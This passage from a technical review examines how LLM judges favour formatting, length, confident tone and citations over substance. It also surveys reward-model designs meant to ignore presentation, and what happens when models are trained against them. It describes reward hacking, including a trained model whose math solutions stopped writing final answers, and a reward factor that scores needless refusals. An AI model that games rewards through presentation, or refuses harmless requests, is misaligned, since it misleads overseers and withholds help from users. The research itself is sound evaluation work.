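| Original | A correct, brief explanation | 4 |
| Padded | The same, plus length that looks like detail | 4 |
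| Bulleted | The same, plus a layout that looks clearer | 4 |
| Overconfident | The same, plus a tone that suggests accuracy | 4 |
| One fact wrong | The same as the original, if the judge misses the wrong digit | 3 |

The rubric gives no credit for padding, bullets or confident phrasing, but content its author didn't think of doesn't affect the score either. An answer still gets 4 whether it adds, correctly, that pasta takes longer to cook at altitude or, wrongly, that salt lowers the boiling point. Someone also has to write a new rubric for every question. A judge that doesn't know the right temperature needs the reference figure to answer the rubric's fourth question reliably.

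Asking for separate scores takes less work, since the same prompt can work for every question. Using Multi-Elo ratings, Wu and Aji found that separate scoring helps, but bad grammar can still lower the accuracy score. If the judge also gives an overall verdict, it has to decide how much each criterion counts.

### How judges weigh explicit criteria

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied how judges reach their verdicts and whether those verdicts track more concrete measures. They first compared eight leading models' scores on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM use questions with known answers, while Arena-Hard uses a GPT-4 judge and Chatbot Arena uses human votes. LiveBench and HELM scores correlated with each other at 0.94, and Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena scores at 0.81. But Arena-Hard scores correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with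 HELM.

They then combined 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 items, all with known answers. They ran it on three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Starting model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Win rate with the GPT-4 judge |
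|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge's win rate for the Magpie model more than doubled, from 18.0% to 40.8%, while the model's knowledge score fell. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judge preferences "do not correlate" with the concrete measures, which is too strong given correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 and a five-point gain in safety. A fairer conclusion is that a large gain with the judge can come with little or no gain on the other tests. The extra wins may reflect something readers value that SOS-Bench doesn't measure, such as more helpful explanations.

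To see how judges weigh criteria, they rewrote the Arena-Hard prompt. The judge had to compare two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The prompt also told it not to favor longer answers and not to mix criteria. Across four judges, the average correlations between models' overall scores and their scores on each criterion were:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
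|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

This correlation doesn't show how much weight the judge gave to style. In a separate analysis of 12,000 verdicts by GPT-4o, scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. A single overall judgment of each answer may have influenced all three scores. The criteria also overlapped, since the prompt defined correctness to include being free of typos and following instructions about style.

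A rewriting experiment provides more direct evidence. Feuer and colleagues altered the highest-scoring model's answers in four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them. The model lost 8% of its score when the wording was made bland and repetitive and 13% when one wrong fact was added to each answer, but 63% when the answers were made concise and 96% when the tone was made sarcastic.

The comparison is somewhat unfair. In the published example, the wrong fact is one reversed piece of advice in a long plan for building a chatbot. The instructions for the concise version were to cut "helpful tips", so that version probably lost useful content. The judge's prompt also called for a friendly tone, so some penalty for sarcasm is correct. Even so, a judge that takes away 96% for sarcasm and 13% for an error isn't treating correctness as the most important criterion, although it was listed first.

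### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compares nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Some strategies add a five-part rubric, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or a reference answer to the prompt. Others combine several verdicts by swapping the order of the answers or taking a majority vote. The most successful strategy puts the rubric and the reasoning request in one prompt and runs it twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time and calling a tie if the verdicts disagree.

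The table gives the percentage of verdicts that match the human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and 200 LLMBar pairs. LLMBar is the conflict test, where the worse answer has superficial appeal.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
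| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama, and made almost no difference for the other two models. The gains for Claude and Flash remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rubric alone did little. Clarity was one of its five criteria, so it was not a content-only rubric, and the judge's choice of winner did not have to follow its rubric scores.

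Some of the gain may come from extra ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Llama did so for 4% of pairs with the plain prompt and 20% with the combined strategy. A judge can match more human labels by calling more ties, without getting better at choosing between answers. On LLMBar, where every pair has a clear winner, Llama's accuracy dropped by 13 points with the combined strategy. Extra ties can't explain Claude's improvement, since Claude called half as many ties with the combined strategy.

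Higher agreement with people also doesn't mean less style bias. Soumik measured style bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose when the content is the same. With the plain prompt, it ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini Pro. (The paper's first version reported 0.76 to 0.92, before a revision that showed every pair in both orders.) Step-by-step reasoning lowered the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The combined strategy lowered it from 0.40 to 0.35 for Llama but raised it from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude, the judge whose agreement with people had improved most.

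Reasoning is the only strategy with evidence of a sizable reduction in style bias itself, and only for two judges. Both still scored well above the human figure, which would be 0.14 on this scale because the two annotators chose markdown 57% of the time. That baseline is shaky because the annotators agreed on only 53% of the 30 pairs, about as often as if they had guessed, and one of them was Soumik.

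Reasoning also seems to have made some judges more favorable to padding. When one answer was longer but had no new facts, GPT-4o went from a slight preference for the shorter answer (−0.04) to a clear preference for the longer one (+0.26). Claude moved in the same direction, from −0.12 to +0.06. This may be because a longer answer gives the judge more material to cover in a written analysis.

Style bias also depended heavily on the topic. Claude and Gemini Pro chose markdown every time on math questions, but their bias on creative writing was 0.00 and 0.25, respectively. Some of the bias on technical questions may be reasonable, since readers may find headings and lists more useful in a derivation than in a story. Soumik recommends removing formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore it, but doesn't report testing either approach.

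### Warnings about presentation

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested a direct warning on conflict pairs built from factual and math questions. In three of their tests, they made the wrong answer more impressive and the right one less so. For example, the wrong answer might begin "It is definitively established that", while the right one said only that something was possible. The warning named and described the bias. Another method gave the judge a second look, in which it checked its first decision for that bias and decided again. The table gives accuracy in percent with the plain prompt, the warning and the second look, in that order.

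| Misleading feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Assertive phrasing | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |

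The warning helped a great deal with fabricated citations, but it didn't help with formatting and barely helped with length. A second look worked better for formatting and length, but it corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 citation errors, while the warning corrected 62. In many of the cases that the second look didn't correct, Claude noted that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its original decision unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

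Formatting rarely led these judges to choose a wrong answer, although four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred formatted answers when the content was the same. The judges and questions differ, but one explanation is that formatting mostly matters when a judge detects little difference in content.

In every citation pair, however, the wrong answer had the citations, so the warning may simply have taught the judges to distrust citations.

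Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, also tested pairs of answers with the same content, adding source labels and evidence blocks to one answer in each pair. An unbiased judge would have called these pairs ties. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Labels that name a source had a stronger effect than extra length or the evidence text alone.

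Citations don't always raise a judge's scores. When Feuer and colleagues added real references to a model's answers, its score fell by almost half, and GPT-4o mini's responses often described the references as unnecessary. Many of them matched the topic but not the answer's claims.

Zhao and colleagues then made the instructions progressively stricter. They started with a warning about citations, moved to a prompt that put correctness first, and finally tried a strict rule for calling ties as a stress test. The strictest prompt ended the preference for citations, and all three judges still chose correct answers over clearly wrong ones at least 93% of the time.

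These instructions also made graders less likely to choose the better-supported answer. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer every time. When the prompt put correctness first, Claude chose it only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and they called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, Claude and DeepSeek chose it 11–15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time.

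Given this instruction, the judges evidently treated anything beyond a correct conclusion as presentation. The strict prompt would have looked like a complete success in a test that used only equal answers and obvious errors. But on a leaderboard of strong models, most answers may be correct and differ mainly in how well they support their conclusions, so the strict prompt would hide most of the differences that matter.

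### Changing what the judge reads

An alternative to telling the judge to ignore presentation is to remove it before judging. The simplest method is to delete the markdown symbols by rule. This leaves the wording intact, but it can destroy table columns or code structure, and it makes no sense if the user asked for a table. Having a model rewrite the answer as plain text is riskier, as RM-Bench's shortened plain-text answers showed.

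Zhao and colleagues tested a more thorough method. In a first call, a model turns each answer into a record with fixed fields, including the final answer, how complete the supporting evidence is, and any unsupported claims. In a second call, the judge compares the records without seeing the original text. On the pairs with a missing step, this brought the share of correct choices back to 96.5–100%, and the judge never chose the worse answer.

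The fields determine what the judge can take into account. A version designed to judge only correctness could still lose the difference in supporting evidence. The full version also asks the first model to note missing support, which is part of the judging, so any presentation bias in that model could affect the record. The method used about four times as many tokens as a single call and cost five to six times as much, roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

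Claim extraction goes further and reduces the answer to a list of short statements. A prompt in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) asks for one fact per item, each understandable without the others and in neutral wording, with no transitions or repetition. The original, padded and bulleted answers about boiling water would all become roughly this list:

- Air pressure falls with altitude.
- Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the surrounding air pressure.
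- Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.
- Water boils at about 93°C at 2,000 meters.

The list removes the differences in presentation, but it also removes the word "so", which showed that the third statement follows from the first two. An answer that stated the same facts without connecting them would explain less but produce the same list.

Extraction can lose other kinds of substance too. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has the model leave out hedges and citations, so the judge may evaluate a firmer claim than the one in the answer. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes two further problems. A claim can become unclear without its context, as when it refers to "the company" without naming it. The judge may also count examples and hypothetical cases as errors if the extractor treats them as factual claims.

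A list of an answer's claims also doesn't show what the answer left out. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a reference answer and asked whether it fully supported, partly supported or did not support another answer. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partly supported. Some prompts had the judge break the answer into claims, some had it break the reference into claims and check which ones the answer covered, and others had it judge the answer as a whole. The table shows the range of accuracy for three judges on TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are misconceptions, and ASQA, where they leave out half of the reference's points.

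| Method | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Omissions (ASQA) |
|---|---|---|
| List the answer's claims | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% |
| List the reference's claims | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% |

Listing the answer's claims worked at least as well as holistic judgment for catching misconceptions, but worse for catching omissions. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers when it listed their claims, compared with 87% when it listed the reference's claims. In a smaller test, a different prompt that mentioned completeness still did worse than the holistic method.

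Listing the reference's claims has the opposite problem, because it treats every difference from the reference as an omission. In Zhang's data, an answer that gives the correct ratification date for the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution counts as incomplete because the reference also covers the amendment's passage. Zhang also labeled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine of the ten incomplete ASQA answers among them as fully supported. Under those labels, the ranking reversed, and listing the answer's claims came out slightly ahead. Because the sample was small and had only one annotator, the reversal mainly shows that the best method depends on whether completeness is part of the task.

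### An exam for procurement adjudicators

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tests two of these remedies, separate criteria and a reference, on the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Candidates have to write a judgment on a set of facts. Three models took the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters. The official examining committee graded their judgments. GPT-4o then graded the same texts, using the correct legal analysis and criteria from the committee's documents. Each table cell gives the committee's score, then GPT-4o's.

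| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed under the committee's scores and passed easily under GPT-4o's. The committee gave 7 of the 10 points for language to both GPT-4.1 and Claude, but no more than a third of the 90 points for everything else. Claude cited articles of law that don't exist, and GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that the case didn't contain. One comment on GPT-4.1's judgment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the committee's members admitted that the texts had at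 first seemed legally sound to them too.

Karp and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's attention to surface features, but Bielik's scores don't fit that explanation well. The committee found Bielik's text too terse to follow and lacking in legal terms, yet GPT-4o gave it 85 points, including 8 for language. Polished prose can't have earned those points, so it seems more likely that GPT-4o was lenient in general or couldn't apply the legal analysis to the texts. With only three texts and one judge model from 2024, the study can't show which explanation is right, and a current model might do much better.

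The wording of the criteria may also have contributed. To score the use of legal provisions, GPT-4o had to decide whether the cited laws existed, were necessary and applied to the case, which takes much of the expertise the exam is meant to test. Narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the judgment applies a particular article to a particular fact, would leave less for GPT-4o to work out. But a lawyer would have to write them for each case, and a judgment that reached a sound result through different reasoning could fail them.

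## Training models against reward models that ignore presentation

The methods described so far grade existing answers. When a model trains against a reward model, it can develop a habit from even a small bias in the reward. Researchers have therefore designed reward models meant to respond only to substance. Most of these designs beat ordinary reward models on fixed pairs of answers. Fewer studies have trained a model against the new reward, and they often use another language model for the final check.

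### How training magnifies a small bias

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that an answer has content $q$ and presentation $s$, and that a grader's score is

$$R = q + b\,s$$

where $b$ is the grader's bias toward presentation. One way to use the score is to generate 16 answers and keep the best one. If $q$ and $s$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then $R$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+b^2}$. The highest of 16 such scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected content of the winning answer is

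$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

Selection raises content by 1.25 when $b = 1$ and by 1.58 when $b = 0.5$. Even a heavily biased grader does fairly well here, because selection can only choose among answers the model already writes.

Training can push answers much further. Training algorithms usually penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, and a quadratic penalty makes the calculation simple:

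$$\max_{q,\,s}\;\; q + b\,s - \frac{q^2}{2c_q} - \frac{s^2}{2c_s}$$

The constants $c_q$ and $c_s$ measure how easily training changes content and presentation. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $q = c_q$ and $s = b\,c_s$. Adding headings is easier than being right more often, so let $c_q = 1$ and $c_s = 10$. Suppose also that heavy presentation slightly annoys readers, so the true value of an answer is $q - 0.2s$.

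| Bias $b$ | Content gained by best of 16 | Content after training | Presentation after training | True value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.69 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 10 | −1 |

Reducing the bias from 1 to 0.3 turns a harmful reward into a useful one, but presentation still changes three times as much as content. A bias of 0.5 reduces the gain from selection by only about a tenth, but it eliminates the benefit of training.

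Correcting the bias for one presentation feature can also make another feature worse. If $b = 1$ and a second feature is just as easy to change but has a bias of 0.5, training moves the second feature by 5. If the first bias is then removed completely and training continues until the total penalty is as large as it was before, content rises from 1 to about 2, but the second feature rises from 5 to 9.8. If the second feature annoys readers as much as the first one did, the true value is zero.

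### ODIN's two heads

*ODIN* (2024) describes an early design that deals with length alone. Instead of the usual single output layer, or head, ODIN has two, and the sum of their scores has to fit the preference labels:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} + r_{\text{length}}$$

Training pushes one head of the reward model to correlate with answer length and the other, the quality head, to be uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length head and train the language model using only the quality head.

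Correcting for length usually makes answers shorter, and the judge tends to favor longer ones, so comparing two trained models by judge score alone would be unfair. *ODIN* varies the training settings and compares how the judge's score changes with answer length under each method. The new reward produced clearly better models by this measure, and its correlation with length almost disappeared. The comparison accounts for the judge's bias toward length, but not for any bias related to formatting or tone.

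A score that is uncorrelated with length doesn't necessarily ignore padding. Suppose content tends to rise with length because worked solutions are longer, so that $q = 0.5\ell + e$, where $\ell$ is length and $e$ is the part of content unrelated to it. A head that is uncorrelated with length can keep only $e = q - 0.5\ell$. Padding that adds one unit of length and no content then lowers the score by half a point, as it should, but a derivation that adds one unit of each raises it by only half a point instead of a full one. Zero correlation also only rules out a straight-line trend. A head that gives its highest scores to answers of medium length can have no correlation with length, and training against it can still push a model toward a particular word count.

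### Designs that go beyond length

Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as editing attributes that should affect the reward and training on the resulting examples. For example, a pair could be two answers about boiling water that differ only in whether they say 93°C or 83°C. Because their presentation is identical, the reward model can fit the label only by distinguishing the temperatures. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead create training pairs by adding an unwanted feature to the losing answer.

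Lu and colleagues measured how much an answer reveals about the question. They collected four answers to each of about 20,000 questions and trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from an answer. The four answers share the question's intent but differ in verbosity and flattery, so the decoder should learn to rely on the intent. They then used the decoder's reconstruction error as a penalty in the reward.

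The decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. It probably detects padding and digressions rather than mistakes, since an answer with the wrong boiling point still makes it obvious what the question was. The decoder can also score refusals of harmful requests as off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the penalty off for pairs in which the preferred answer has a much higher error than the rejected one.

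Other designs change the reward model's internal representation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, introduce CausalRM, which splits the internal state into two lists of numbers. The first, with 128 numbers, should contain what matters for the reward, and the second, with 512, should contain everything else. Several pressures shape the split during training:

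- The reward head receives only the first list and has to predict the preference labels.
- Another head learns to predict the labels from the second list, while training changes the encoder to make this prediction fail.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original internal state from both lists, so the encoder can't simply discard information.
- A penalty limits how much information each list carries.

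Nobody has to specify which features count as presentation. But if annotators tended to choose longer answers, length helps predict the labels. Making the second list useless for prediction then removes length from that list, and the reward head still gains accuracy by using length. Only the limit on information discourages the reward head from doing so, and that limit applies to useful features too.

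BNRM, from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, builds the score from 1,024 factors:

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\;\; \Phi_k \ge 0$$

Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ is present in an answer, and $\Phi_k$ is its weight across all answers. The model treats both as uncertain and initially assumes that most are close to zero. Duan and colleagues expect this sparsity to suppress accidental correlations, since only a few factors can contribute to any score.

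This structure also lets researchers inspect what the reward model has learned. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe three of the 20 factors with the largest weights. One responds to numbered steps, bullet lists and subheadings, and GPT-5 described it as capturing instructional style more than correctness. Another responds to harmful instructions and to needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon. No factor can lower the score in this design, so both add to it whenever they are present. The sparse model therefore still rewards some presentation, although this would be harder to see in an ordinary reward model.

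*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes CIRM, which intervenes when a reward model scores an answer and leaves its training unchanged. CIRM looks for neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or word overlap with the question, and fixes each one at its median value. This gives an estimate of the controlled direct effect, which length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates by regression.

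In one example, a long, formatted answer about autumn leaves invents an "autumn hormone", while a short answer is correct. The false answer originally scored −3.03 and the correct one −3.05. With the neurons fixed, the false answer scored −3.13 and the correct one −3.06, so the correct answer ranked higher. The method assumes that these neurons respond to little besides presentation, but a neuron that tracks length may also track completeness.

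### What preference labels can identify

A reward model could fit the labels equally well by rewarding completeness or length. Identifiability theorems state conditions under which the data allow only one separation of substance from presentation, apart from different ways of encoding the same information. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two such theorems.

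The first theorem covers a measurable unwanted attribute, such as length. It assumes that an invertible process generates the text from hidden variables, and that changing the attribute noticeably shifts the distribution of every unwanted variable. Under these conditions, a model can recover all the hidden variables that are independent of the attribute, which the theorem calls "bias-free". But if complete answers are usually longer, completeness depends on length and may not count as bias-free. A model could then satisfy the guarantee and still make the same mistake as ODIN's quality head.

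The second theorem needs no measured attribute, but it does need several annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some subset $A_k$ of the hidden variables, and that their preferences vary enough. A model can then recover the variables they all use:

$$Z_{\text{shared}} = \bigcap_{k} Z_{A_k}$$

For example, suppose one annotator cares about accuracy, completeness and lists, and another cares about accuracy, completeness and jokes. The shared variables are accuracy and completeness, as intended. But if both annotators like lists, lists stay in the reward, and if one ignores completeness, completeness drops out. The theorem isolates substance only if every annotator uses all of it and no presentation feature appeals to everyone. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the annotators would look exactly like a real preference.

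Yang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for CausalRM. The theorem assumes that presentation has no effect on the labels once the relevant features are known, which rules out annotators who are swayed by presentation. It also assumes data from several environments that differ only in presentation, and a learned representation with the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's training procedure doesn't use environment labels, so nothing directly enforces that the distributions match. These theorems help explain when such methods could work, but they don't guarantee that a reward model trained on ordinary preference data ignores presentation.

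### Results on fixed answers

The table compares each design with an ordinary reward model, or with the same reward model before the change. All figures except the correlations are accuracies on pairs of answers.

| Design | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question reconstruction (Lu and colleagues) | RewardBench | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| CausalRM | Math, five unfamiliar datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
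| CausalRM | Chat, with a misleading opening phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| BNRM, small model | RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| BNRM, strong 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| BNRM, small model | Correlation of reward with length | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| CIRM, 2-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| CIRM, 7-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Ng and colleagues | Worst case with a misleading agreement phrase | 47% | 63% |

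The most direct evidence for CausalRM comes from a test in which Yang and colleagues added the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM. The phrase helped predict the training labels, so CausalRM resisted it better than its objective alone would lead us to expect. Without the limits on information, CausalRM's accuracy fell to 46.0%, so those limits seem to account for much of its resistance.

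The evidence on length is more mixed. BNRM's score correlated much less with length than an ordinary reward model's did. But on RM-Bench, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points on easy pairs and by only 2.7 on hard ones, which widened the gap between the two. The lower correlation with length therefore didn't make the model less dependent on elaborate presentation in general.

Yang and colleagues also tested ODIN on math answers. They grouped preferred answers by length and calculated the standard deviation of the average reward across groups, which was 0.12 for ODIN and 0.03 for CausalRM. This result is weaker than the one in ODIN's original paper, but some of the variation may reflect the questions, since longer solutions often belong to harder questions. Reward models learn only from differences between answers to the same question, so scores for different questions are not strictly comparable.

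The ordinary reward models in this test gave longer math answers lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias in chat. A fixed length penalty chosen for chat would have made the bias against longer math answers worse.

The experiments by Ng and colleagues are further from practice. They used the older models BERT and GPT-2, assumed the unwanted attribute was known in advance, and did not train a language model against the resulting reward model. Their method avoided the worst failures of the ordinary reward model, but its worst-case accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

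### Results after training

Most of the training experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The CIRM study uses direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs that the reward model has already ranked.

| Reward | Model trained | Training | Reference score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM, math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PPO, one epoch | Correct final answers | 89.6%, against 83.1% with an ordinary reward |
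| CausalRM, chat | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for chat | PPO, one epoch | Qwen3-Max as judge | Won 51.3% and lost 16.1% against training with an ordinary reward |
| BNRM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PPO, one epoch on 20,000 prompts | GPT-4.1 as judge | Won 49.9% and lost 22.4% against the untrained model |
| BNRM | Same | Same | Two experts, 50 pairs | Won 51% and lost 31% against the untrained model |
| CIRM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it | DPO, one epoch on 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 Turbo as judge, corrected for length | 0.4 to 4.4 points better than without CIRM |

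Lu and colleagues used their reward model to select answers rather than to train a model. It chose shorter answers with higher length-controlled win rates. The calculation above suggests that a reward model can select answers well and still fail when a model is trained against it.

The math experiment has the best reference score, because final answers are either right or wrong. The table below adds two reward models. GoalRM learns to represent the goal a solution is working toward, while InfoRM limits the information that reaches the reward head but doesn't split it into two lists. The first two columns of figures show accuracy on fixed pairs and accuracy after training, both on the five unfamiliar datasets. In the last test, Yang and colleagues replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and checked whether the reward fell.

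| Reward model | Accuracy on fixed pairs | Trained model's accuracy | Reward fell for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 80.0% | – |
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% | 70.1% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% | 29.1% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% | 86.1% |

InfoRM scored only half a point below the ordinary reward model on fixed pairs, but the model trained against it lost 30 points of accuracy. The trained model's solutions often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format. The answer-replacement test would have given some warning of this. InfoRM's reward usually didn't fall when the final answer became wrong, so the model had little to gain in reward by writing one.

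InfoRM's collapse on math is the closest thing to a failed replication among these studies, since its developers presented it as a defense against this kind of exploitation. But the team that ran the test has a competing method and set a much stronger limit on information for InfoRM than for CausalRM (a weight of 0.1, as InfoRM's developers recommend, against 0.001). When Duan and colleagues ran PPO on chat prompts, InfoRM left average benchmark scores almost unchanged, so the collapse may come from applying the 0.1 weight to math.

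GoalRM doesn't separate out presentation, yet training against it recovered most of the gain. This also makes the case for CausalRM less clear, because representing the task better may matter more here than removing irrelevant features.

The chat results are harder to interpret because language models supplied the reference scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5 also preferred the CausalRM-trained model to the one trained with an ordinary reward. Since three judges agreed, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one judge, but all three could share the same preferences. Yang and colleagues also did not correct the win rates for length.

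The BNRM study did include two human experts, but they compared the trained model with the untrained one. Their votes therefore suggest that training helped, but not that an ordinary reward model would have done worse. The experts also disagreed about how much it helped. One preferred the trained model in 52% of pairs and the untrained one in 42%, while the other's figures were 50% and 20%.

Duan and colleagues also ran eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For another model, OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, they report an average of 62.3% after training with BNRM, barely above the 62.1% average of the eight scores they list for the untrained model. They give the untrained average as 55.7%, which doesn't match those scores. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and by 5.5 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Training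 against what appears to be the unmodified version of the same reward model produced an average of 62.8%.

The listed scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do increase, from 67.5% to 75.0%, but by less than the reported 12 points. Nearly all of the increase came from two tests. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on a reading test. Training on 20,000 chat prompts is unlikely to have taught the model so many facts, but it may have changed how the model formats short answers. In that case, part of the gain would come from presentation.

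### When the reference score shares the bias

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a plain length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character. Each table cell gives the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, followed by its uncorrected win rate, both in percent.

| Trained model and reward model | Original reward | Length penalty | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2-billion-parameter reward model | 37.5 / 47.5 | 44.5 / 40.2 | 41.9 / 50.1 |
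| Llama, 7-billion-parameter reward model | 37.8 / 49.7 | 44.0 / 46.9 | 39.5 / 51.2 |
| Gemma, 2-billion-parameter reward model | 58.8 / 57.2 | 61.5 / 50.0 | 59.2 / 56.6 |
| Gemma, 7-billion-parameter reward model | 55.3 / 58.6 | 61.0 / 54.6 | 57.8 / 60.5 |

The length penalty beats CIRM in all four comparisons on the corrected score but loses all four on the uncorrected score. Shinoda and colleagues treat the penalty's lower uncorrected win rates as evidence that it overcorrects. That may be partly right, since some of the lost text was probably useful. But the uncorrected score also reflects the judge's preference for long answers, so a successful correction could lower it without making the answers worse. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may share the biases of the models they evaluate.

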